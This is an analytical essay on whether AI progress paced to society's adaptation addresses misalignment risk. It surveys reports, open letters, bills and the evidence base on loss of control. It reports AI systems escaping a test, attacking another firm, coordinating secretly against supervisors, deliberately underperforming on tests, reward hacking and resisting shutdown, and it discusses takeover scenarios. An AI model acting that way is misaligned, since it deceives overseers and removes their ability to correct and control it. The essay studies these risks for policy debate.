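# Is society's speed of adaptation the right pace for AI if misalignment is the main risk?

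## What it means to pace AI by society's ability to adapt

Pacing AI means deliberately limiting how fast AI systems become more capable, without necessarily stopping their development. Support for the idea used to come mostly from skeptics, academics and opponents of data centers. In the summer of 2026, co-founders and chief scientists of the leading AI companies took it up as well, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One common proposal is to match the pace to society's speed of adaptation, so that AI improves no faster than legislatures, regulators, schools and labor markets can adjust to it. This is fairly easy to defend if the main concern is disruption, but much harder to judge if the concern is an AI system that pursues aims nobody meant it to have.

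Suppose a country has done everything the answer asks for. It has passed AI laws, funded a regulator, and retrained the people whose work went to software. A developer there then finishes training a model stronger than any before it, and nobody inside or outside the company can tell whether the model will behave as intended once it has real work and access to computers. It is an open question whether this country is any safer from the model than one that did none of those things.

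The uncertainty about the model, at least, is real. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce, states that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended. Nor can developers give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a given harmful behavior. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

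### The terms of the dispute

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. This can happen even when no one has been careless. Training rewards a model for meeting a mathematical objective, and as Bengio and colleagues explain, that objective often captures only part of what the developer wants. For example, a company may train a model to predict the next word of a text when it wants a product that gives accurate and helpful answers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that the divergence may stay hidden until the system has more autonomy or capability, so a system's good behavior now is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

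Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, limit or shut down AI systems. It differs from misalignment, which is a property of the system itself. A misaligned model that engineers can still switch off is a fault, possibly an expensive one, but if the model has copied itself onto machines they cannot reach, they may have lost control. Much of the argument for strong institutions is about keeping the first situation from becoming the second.

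Institutional capacity means the staff, knowledge, legal powers and procedures that enable public and private bodies to judge and act on AI risks. It includes developers' own security teams and outside testing firms. The four components do not substitute well for one another. For example, a regulator that has the power to block a model but no staff who can interpret the test results has little capacity.

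*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower working definition of pacing than the one above. It defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. The frontier is the highest level of capability that exists at the time. On this definition, a government that delayed public releases but let companies train and use ever stronger models internally would slow public access without pacing the frontier.

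Under the adaptation benchmark, AI capabilities should advance no faster than social institutions can adjust. Under the safety benchmark, each step in capability should wait for adequate evidence that the system is aligned and that its developer can hold it securely. This evidence might be presented in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The country described earlier meets the adaptation benchmark but fails the safety benchmark. Conversely, a developer could have excellent evidence that its model is aligned in a country whose labor market the model would upend within a year. A rule that lets AI proceed in one of these cases may forbid it in the other, so it matters which rule people have in mind when they ask for more time.

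### Absorbing change and governing it

"Adaptation" itself has two meanings, and a good deal of the dispute turns on which of them a speaker intends.

A society can adapt to AI in two senses. It can absorb the changes AI brings, as when workers move to other jobs, schools alter what they teach and how they examine it, and welfare systems support people who lose income. It can also learn to govern AI, which involves legislatures giving agencies powers over developers, agencies hiring people who understand the technology, courts and inspectors enforcing the rules, and someone acquiring the authority to act in an emergency.

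Absorbing change and governing AI affect the risk of misalignment differently. Wage insurance, which pays a worker part or all of the gap between an old salary and a lower new one, may be excellent policy, but it doesn't change the aims a model picked up in training. A legal power to block models that fail an outside test can keep a misaligned model from being released, but only if the test detects the misalignment. A critic who objects that adaptation doesn't improve alignment is therefore right about the direct effects of absorbing change, but still has to show that the objection applies to governing. A defender who begins with job losses and ends with emergency powers has switched from absorbing change to governing.

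The two meanings also imply different speeds. A legislature could in principle set up and staff an AI agency long before a labor market settled into new occupations. If AI development must wait for society to adapt, the length of the wait could depend greatly on which meaning is used.

### Who asks for time, and for what

The clearest case of adaptation as absorption comes from economists. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates released a short statement on the economic consequences of advanced AI. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), the signatories urge governments and businesses to prepare at once for a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and happen far more quickly. A reader who mainly feared misalignment would find little to disagree with in that demand, but it would do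 little to reduce that risk.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another firm, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that the industry may have to pace development. The purpose was to allow "enough time for society to harden around these new capability levels" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Hardening a computer system means closing off the ways into it. If Altman meant it in that sense, he was asking for time for banks, hospitals and software companies to repair their weaknesses before models able to exploit them became common.

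Hardening systems belongs with absorbing change, even though it has nothing to do with jobs. Bengio and colleagues class such measures under societal resilience, the ability of wider systems to resist, absorb and recover from harms connected with AI. Hardening changes neither the model nor who is in charge of it. It helps somewhat against misalignment, because a repaired server resists both misaligned models and human criminals, but only once a model has begun to misbehave. In any case, one sentence from a podcast is weak evidence. Axios reports that Altman told journalists that same week that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, which sounds more like governing.

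Also on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that has since gathered 1,386 signatures. The signatories write that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. The signatories argue that industry, government and society may therefore want a way to slow down while they deal with "emerging risks", improve security and strengthen "oversight".

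That list leaves out jobs, schools and welfare, so the signatories lean toward adaptation as governing. It also leaves out the word "alignment", though "emerging risks" is broad enough to cover it and many other risks. The signatories could have meant either of two things by "oversight". In politics it means public bodies supervising companies, while in alignment research it means the methods people use to check an AI system's work, including work they could not have done themselves.

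Some of them evidently did have different things in mind. By the evening of July 28, 70 signatories had left public comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) preserved in a plain-text copy in *Pacing the Frontier*. Zachary Kenton, who leads an oversight research team at Google, wants time for technical work on safety and alignment. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wants states and societies to be able to prepare and adapt. Nate Kratzer of Meta mentions catastrophic outcomes first, then the economic and cultural shocks that a slowdown would give society time to deal with. The comment closest to the safety benchmark is from Xerxes Dotiwalla, also of Google. He writes that we can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters, and he wants the option of a slowdown until we can.

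The signatories could all sign the same letter because it commits them to so little. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need, and nobody has to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They want a workable way to slow down, because no company or country wants to do so alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that signing the letter does not mean agreeing with the other signatories. The letter is good evidence that people who build these systems are worried about speed, but it cannot settle which benchmark should govern that speed, since people on both sides of the question signed it.

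In September 2026, five state legislators who sponsored frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They call on the companies to agree on a pacing framework that third parties can verify, and to keep cooperating until progress on alignment and safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. This is much closer to the safety benchmark than to the adaptation benchmark, although legislators might be expected to favor waiting for legislatures. They insist that the framework would not replace government action, but they concede that AI is likely to move faster than governments currently do, so they turn to the companies first.

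### Months against years

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about that mismatch of speeds in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, he writes, and in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data center.

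Amodei uses both meanings of adaptation, in separate chapters. In the chapter on public safety, he proposes governing AI. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft. In the chapter on economics, he proposes absorbing AI's effects through wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants and, if the demand for labor falls permanently, long-term income support.

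The economic chapter is also where Amodei writes of policy "buying us time", which it would do by slowing job loss, while the models could go on improving at full speed. In the June essay, he mostly urges closing the gap between AI and institutions by making institutions faster. He did not ask for the models to slow down as well until September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Bengio and colleagues describe the same gap. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In February 2026 they reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase in a year. As an illustration, if that rate held for the three years a bill might take to come into force, a law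 drafted for agents that can do half-hour tasks would apply to agents that can do tasks that take a person more than thirteen hours.

Such a law can also fail to cover the models it was meant to cover. Some existing rules use the amount of computing power that went into training a model to decide whether it needs closer scrutiny. Developers have since learned to get better results by letting a finished model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A threshold based only on training may not account for that gain, even if officials did their work on time.

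Lawmakers are therefore held back both by slow procedure and by late evidence about what to require. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which early action may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Amodei reports a version of this dilemma at Anthropic. When the company fixed a rigid list of safety requirements in advance, items that turned out to matter very little were likely to take up most of the compliance effort, and some of the largest risks were missing from the list. Slower frontier development would give legislatures more time per model. For misalignment, though, they would also need to know whether a given system is aligned. Only research can establish that, and it may or may not go faster because legislatures have caught up.

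### What the condition does

The discussion so far does not settle how much of the danger comes from misalignment. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (including labor market disruption). They do not name a main risk, and the people who call for pacing do not agree on one either.

The ranking matters because the adaptation benchmark suits some of these risks better than others. When the harm comes from change that outruns people's ability to adjust, slowing the change to the speed of adjustment removes most of the harm, almost by definition. But a misaligned model that arrives three years later, in a well-prepared country, is still misaligned. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to change which models developers train, which of them they deploy, or whether people can still stop one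 that goes wrong.

The question is what pace would be right if misalignment is the main risk, and it can be answered without first proving that misalignment is the main risk. A reader who expects mass unemployment or deliberate misuse to do more damage could accept the answer and, without contradiction, want AI to move at a different speed.

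## The objection: prepared institutions do not make an AI system aligned

Critics of the adaptation benchmark seldom write their case out in full, but it comes to something like this:

1. The main risk from advanced AI is misalignment that leads to loss of control.
2. Aligning a highly capable system takes technical knowledge that nobody has yet.
3. Society does not produce that knowledge by adapting to AI.
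4. Adaptation does not make up for the lack of it either, because institutions may not notice and correct a misaligned system before the damage is permanent.
5. So a pace set by society's speed of adaptation leaves the main risk about where it was.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold. Few researchers dispute that the knowledge is missing. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give the example of Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models further on a narrow task and were surprised that the models then misbehaved in many unrelated ones. They wrote that a mature science of alignment would have predicted this.

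The rest of the argument is more open to dispute. Critics tend to challenge one part of it at a time, so the objection has four versions, and an answer to one may not answer another.

### The wrong bottleneck

If progress on AI safety is limited by how little we know about aligning a model, passing laws and retraining workers won't remove that limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he imagines asking an aerospace engineer to build a contagious virus that reverses aging, using the same careful procedures that get space probes to Mars. The engineer would have to refuse, because those procedures make sure that a design which should work in theory also works in practice, and science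 has no good theory of what such a virus would look like. If alignment is in the same state, a well-run agency can tell a developer to stop but can't explain how to build an aligned model.

A labor ministry will not discover how to align a model, but society also includes the people who fund research. Uuk and colleagues write that capability research gets orders of magnitude more money than safety research. A legislature could change that ratio, and producing the missing knowledge would then be part of society's adaptation. However, a country could meet the adaptation benchmark without funding any alignment research.

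Delay might also help alignment incidentally, since researchers get the same extra months as legislatures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), quotes two people with similar views. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, argues that human slowness used to leave a buffer between one model and the next, which researchers used to develop new alignment techniques while everyone else adapted and secured their systems. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, would use slower development to pursue much better interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), stronger ways of controlling models, a big effort to automate alignment research, and well-funded independent auditors with plenty of practice. Such auditors are an institution, so in his view at least, the technical and institutional work overlap. But somebody still has to do the research during the delay, and the labor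 market could adjust to AI even if nobody did.

Uuk and colleagues point out that developers might be able to control even a misaligned system if the safety measures around it are good enough. Whether any measures would be good enough for a very capable system is disputed. The missing knowledge is therefore fatal only if institutions can't catch and contain a misaligned model, and the next two versions of the objection give reasons to think they can't.

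### No second try

Societies mostly adapt by trial and error. When a bridge falls, for example, an inquiry finds out why and the building code changes. This works because people are still around to hold the inquiry. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, which would leave no one to investigate the failure or change the rules.

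Yudkowsky argues in a 2026 essay that earlier experience might not be enough. People can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to kill them. What they learn then has to hold for systems that are strong enough, because if it doesn't, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. But the extra strength changes the conditions, since a capable system can work out whether an attempt to seize power would succeed. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

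He takes his examples from engineering and war. In November 1982, engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to improve how it used its battery. They had planned for errors, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another update to correct the mistake.

France began the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. Its generals left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an invader to need at least three days to get through, long enough to move troops there. In May 1940 the German army got through too quickly for that, and France fell. Some readers disputed the essay's military history, and one cited a historian's view that the French built the line to channel an attack into the Low Countries. It is still a good example here because the line was a case of adaptation, and France's preparations failed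 despite eleven years, a great deal of public money and recent experience of war.

An irreversible failure need not be likely, though. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) observes that anyone who drinks from a bottle of water gets only one try at finding out whether it contains deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost never does. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing in similar conditions where mistakes do less harm. And they can learn from failures that are not catastrophic, for example by catching an AI system trying to take over.

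Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn something from earlier failures but doubts that they can learn enough. One commenter on his essay replied that this is a disagreement about degree, and that the essay gives no argument to settle how much people could carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones. That criticism seems right, and it applies to the optimists too. Jakub Kraus reaches a similar conclusion about the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

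Another commenter thought the crux is what kind of failure to expect. If misalignment produces a model that schemes to seize power, people may not recover from the first serious failure. They will see and survive many failures if it instead produces models that cheat on their tasks or clumsily pursue the wrong goal. A third commenter quotes Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, who thinks systems may start deceiving people before they are any good at it, which would leave some chances to learn.

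In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that we should expect and even welcome survivable failures like this one. It compares the attack to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected 10% of the machines on the internet in 1988 and led industry and government to prepare for deliberate attacks. But people mainly learned from the worm to secure computers, and there was no question about the program's goals. A society could respond to the Hugging Face attack in the same way and end up much better defended, without learning why the agents behaved as they did.

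Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a "first critical try", which he ties to AI having a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. A single system might have this advantage, but Carlsmith thinks we can work to prevent that by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any one system. Several systems might have it jointly if they could coordinate, which is harder to prevent because people would probably be relying on some AI systems to restrain others. Many systems might also grab power without coordinating. If they did so within a short period, they might overwhelm people, and Carlsmith thinks this danger is harder still to rule out. Over a longer period, people would have more chance to notice and correct each case.

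Institutions and hardened infrastructure help make the rest of the world strong, so adaptation could delay or even prevent the point at which society could not recover from a single failure. But society would have to keep up with the strongest AI system in existence, even if its developer has not released it.

A slower pace would seem to help with that, but only if people can tell that something is going wrong. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay put his argument in terms of control theory, saying that a system fails when it goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. But the Mars Observer, another of Yudkowsky's examples, went wrong slowly. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve and built up for eleven months on the way to Mars, then exploded when the engine restarted. The ground crew had plenty of time to respond but didn't know anything was wrong.

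### The hidden stage

Workers, schools and courts usually first encounter a model when its developer releases it. By then, the developer may have spent months training it and using it inside the company. Such use is called internal deployment, and it can also happen without a public release. If the model is misaligned, harm may begin during this use, before the public has anything to adapt to.

Wage insurance and new school curricula would have made no difference to the Hugging Face attack, which began inside OpenAI, or to how long the company took to discover it. Mowshowitz writes that for months the models OpenAI was training had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company detected this only after the attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their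 supervisors had asked. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders states in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, but the release does not give the dates behind that figure.

Governing could have made some difference, because a legislature can write rules that apply long before a model is released. The progressive news site Common Dreams describes an outline for legislation that Amodei published on November 30, 2026. He would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and would place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". He also raises the possibility of making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

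So this version of the objection is decisive against absorbing change as a safeguard, and against laws that begin to apply at release. It counts for less against laws that cover training, but legal access would help only if inspectors knew what to look for. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any inspector is likely to get, and by Mowshowitz's account they missed the message board for months. Carlsmith adds that we won't necessarily know when a first critical try is happening.

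### False reassurance

The versions of this objection so far imply that the adaptation benchmark does too little. It could also do harm if people take readiness for disruption as a sign that the AI itself is safe. Even in a country that adapts well, the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about them may widen every year, and no indicator of social adjustment would show it.

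Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, made a related criticism of Amodei's outline, which includes safety testing and a government power to block models. They argued that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that companies could then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If the outline could create false confidence even with its safeguards, a benchmark with no safety test is more exposed to the same problem.

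Technical measures can be misleading in a similar way. Uuk and colleagues cite a finding that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rise and fall with a model's general capability. A developer can therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. They also warn that a model might deliberately underperform on a pass-or-fail test to hide what it can do.

A society can meet the adaptation benchmark without any progress on alignment. The critics' prediction that officials and voters would relax is a guess about psychology and politics, and they offer little evidence for it. A competent agency might just as well make people more worried by publishing its findings.

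### Why some would halt AI rather than pace it

People who think developers get only one try at aligning AI, and that the knowledge needed to succeed is far off, see little use in a slower pace. They expect that slowing development without stopping it would only delay the creation of a system that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky writes that the most basic skill of a wise engineer is to recognize projects far beyond present understanding and not attempt them.

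This conclusion usually goes with a high estimate of the danger. In an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill grants that someone could logically put the chance of ruin at 10% and still think a global moratorium was the only viable way to reduce it, but he says he doesn't know anyone who holds that view. He also thinks the position in Yudkowsky and Soares's book comes closer than his own to relying on a single strategy.

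The clearest political version of the demand is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. Axios noted that the full text was not yet out and that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

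The permanent ban fits the argument from irreversibility. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition is broad, and a lawyer might try to apply it to models already in use. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

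The temporary pause rests on different reasoning. It would last until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This is close to an adaptation benchmark for governing, with development halted until the benchmark is met. Judging by the summary, development could resume once the institution was ready, even if no one had learned how to align a model. A critic who thinks laws are the wrong bottleneck should therefore be uneasy about this half of the bill too, unless the regulator's rules required evidence of alignment, for instance in a safety case. The bill does cover the hidden stage, since the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle.

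Halting AI would still require capable institutions. Under the bill, officials would have to recognize superintelligence and supervise both its destruction and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. They would also have to persuade other countries to follow. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said a ban is also a one-shot problem. Amodei, in his November outline, calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Someone who accepts the no-second-try argument would reject the last claim, and the rest of Amodei's case would then be much weaker.

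### What the October 2026 review found

All of this assumes that misalignment is the main risk, so it matters how good the evidence is. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. They assessed how strong the experimental evidence was and which way the results pointed, but did not estimate the probability of losing control.

Three of the authors independently judged each study on construct validity (whether a test measures what its designers claim), content validity (whether it covers the whole property), and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment). They scored each kind of validity as reasonable, needing caution, or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" score made the study's evidence "speculative". Mostly cautionary scores made the property "weakly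 plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the result, and mostly reasonable scores made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The authors then combined the studies of each property and checked how stricter or more generous raters might have judged it.

| Property | Studies | Judgment | Stricter raters | More generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting on its own) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
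| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that works only in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
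| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to reach a goal) | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Some studies count toward more than one property. Lynch and colleagues (2025), for example, put 16 models into staged crises and found behavior that looked like resistance to shutdown. But the design made harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than protecting themselves. The reviewers scored the study as needing caution on all three counts, so it is only weak evidence of self-preservation.

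The overall verdict that loss of control is "weakly plausible" summarizes this table. The reviewers did not combine the properties into one estimate, because nobody has a tested model of how they interact. The label does not mean "unlikely", but it is not confirmation either, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favored striking results. Three of the six authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, and even they did not find strong evidence.

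The review is limited because it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and because realistic experiments on the most dangerous properties may be too risky to run. The age of the evidence may help explain its finding on situational awareness, which seems to conflict with the more recent report by Bengio and colleagues that models have become better at telling tests from real use. The reviewers also set a demanding standard, because a model that recognizes a test may have memorized it.

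Newer evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* described three incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic crossed the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems without specific authorization. It placed all three at Level 2 of its scale of loss-of-control risk. Because the targets were real, the incidents partly address the complaint that the evidence is artificial. They are weaker on construct validity, because investigators cannot tell from an incident whether a model was pursuing a lasting aim of its own or pushing too hard at its assigned task.

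This evidence as a whole is enough to justify planning for loss of control, but it does not show that misalignment is a greater danger than misuse or economic disruption. The reviewers did not try to rank these dangers, and they advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

### If AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known argument that the condition is false. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They use "normal" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat it. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

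The argument of *AI as Normal Technology* begins with speed. Narayanan's slides on it separate new methods from products, early adoption and, finally, adaptation. A company can improve a model in months, but people and organizations take much longer to rebuild their work around it. The argument about control is more relevant to misalignment. According to the critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*, *AI as Normal Technology* considers superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expects people and organizations to stay in charge, with controlling AI becoming a growing share of human work. Alignment is only one means of control. A published summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task.

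Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified this position more than they have changed it. In September 2025, they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in which they warned against judging their thesis by a single model's success or failure. They were addressing readers who had accepted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them, but the same advice would apply to readers who rejected it because a model impressed them.

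In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) examined whether AI is normal. Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but not their argument about risk, on the grounds that AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers did not foresee. They replied that the two arguments are separate. Slow adoption protects workers from sudden displacement, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. To deal with misuse, they rely on societal resilience. They consider attempts to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation brittle, because these depend on a single chokepoint and rivals can catch up within months.

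This concession matters for anyone who cites slow adoption as a reason not to worry. A misaligned system, like a human attacker, could do harm without waiting for companies to reorganize. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is about misuse and barely addresses an AI system with aims of its own. It also came before the incidents of July 2026, which count against the expectation that ordinary controls will be enough. Access limits and monitoring are the sort of measures that failed at OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI applied them badly and that better engineering would fix the problem.

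If they are right about control, the objection is much weaker. Knowledge of alignment would no longer be the bottleneck, because auditors and engineers could keep a misaligned system within limits. No system would gain a decisive advantage, so failures would be local and society could learn from them in the usual way. Models would still pass through a hidden stage, but company security and inspection would deal with faults there. Officials could still be falsely reassured, but about misuse and accidents rather than an AI takeover.

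Society's speed of adaptation would not automatically be the right pace, however. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI use already spreads as fast as organizations can change, and they focus on resilience. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare, but they are wary of restricting what companies may release. On their account, there would be much less reason to hold back frontier AI, whether to let society adapt or to work on alignment.

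## What pace alignment work itself would require

Narayanan and Kapoor may be wrong that auditors and access limits can control a misaligned system. If they are, people need to find out whether each new model is aligned before giving it more power. The safety benchmark makes this the condition for going further, but doesn't set a speed. Development could continue at its current pace if good evidence arrived every month, or stop for years if none did.

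### Why alignment research needs time even if AI does it

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, discusses the question of time in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks safe development depends on three "security factors". Safety progress means getting better at building more capable AI without losing control of it. Risk evaluation means being able to tell how dangerous a step in capability would be. Capability restraint means being able to slow down or stop when a step is too dangerous.

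A developer that can't evaluate risk won't know when to stop, even if it is able to. Matching AI's pace to society's speed of adaptation has this weakness, because it restrains development without providing a way to evaluate risk.

Carlsmith's basic argument is that safety progress takes time, and people will fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. Some opponents of restraint deny that this could happen. He writes that those who admit it could are in effect planning to die in the cases where survival requires slowing down.

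One reply is that AI systems will soon do the alignment research themselves. Carlsmith puts a lot of hope in this, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but he says it would still matter how much time the AIs had. Suppose people would need two years to solve a set of alignment problems, and a new generation of models arrives every year. The solutions would come two generations late. AI agents that worked four times as fast would finish in six months, but if they also sped up capability research fourfold, a new generation would arrive every three months and the solutions would still be two generations late. To catch up, developers would have to assign more of the agents to alignment or slow capability research.

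Carlsmith accepts that the harms of restraint could outweigh its benefits even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. For example, restraint may concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian states. The strict form of the safety benchmark doesn't allow for this trade-off, because it treats safety evidence as an absolute condition. Carlsmith also disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and push almost entirely for restraint.

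### What changed after 2023

Extra time is only useful if researchers have something to do with it. Amodei says this is why a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, so researchers can learn from them how to build AI well and what goes wrong when someone builds it badly.

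Amodei was persuaded to ask for a slower pace in September 2026 because AI had begun to contribute much more to building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents more capable than OpenAI's but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. More time for public deliberation would also help, but it isn't the main reason he gives.

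These figures give a rough estimate of the pace Amodei has in mind. If the botnet marks the critical level, 6 to 12 months of progress at the current pace would take an additional one or two years, so developers would be working at between a half and a fifth of their current speed. Amodei says progress will still seem fast, which is more plausible at half speed than at a fifth.

The comparison with bacteria is a good argument against having paused in 2023, but it makes it hard to choose when to pause. If researchers learn the most from the most capable models, a month of delay is more useful the closer developers are to the dangerous level. But nobody knows exactly where that level is, and a company that waits until the last moment to pause may pause too late. Amodei also has to assume that lessons from today's models will hold for much stronger ones, which Yudkowsky denies. If Yudkowsky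 is right, a year or two of experiments on current models could leave researchers confident in methods that fail on stronger ones.

### What a developer would have to show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and ties them to the decision to deploy a system. For AI, the deployment decision is too late to start, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applied the method to development, including training and fine-tuning.

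OpenAI's own rules have moved in the same direction. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as biology needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only one with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. OpenAI went further on September 28, 2026, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, and it may learn that cheating also earns rewards.

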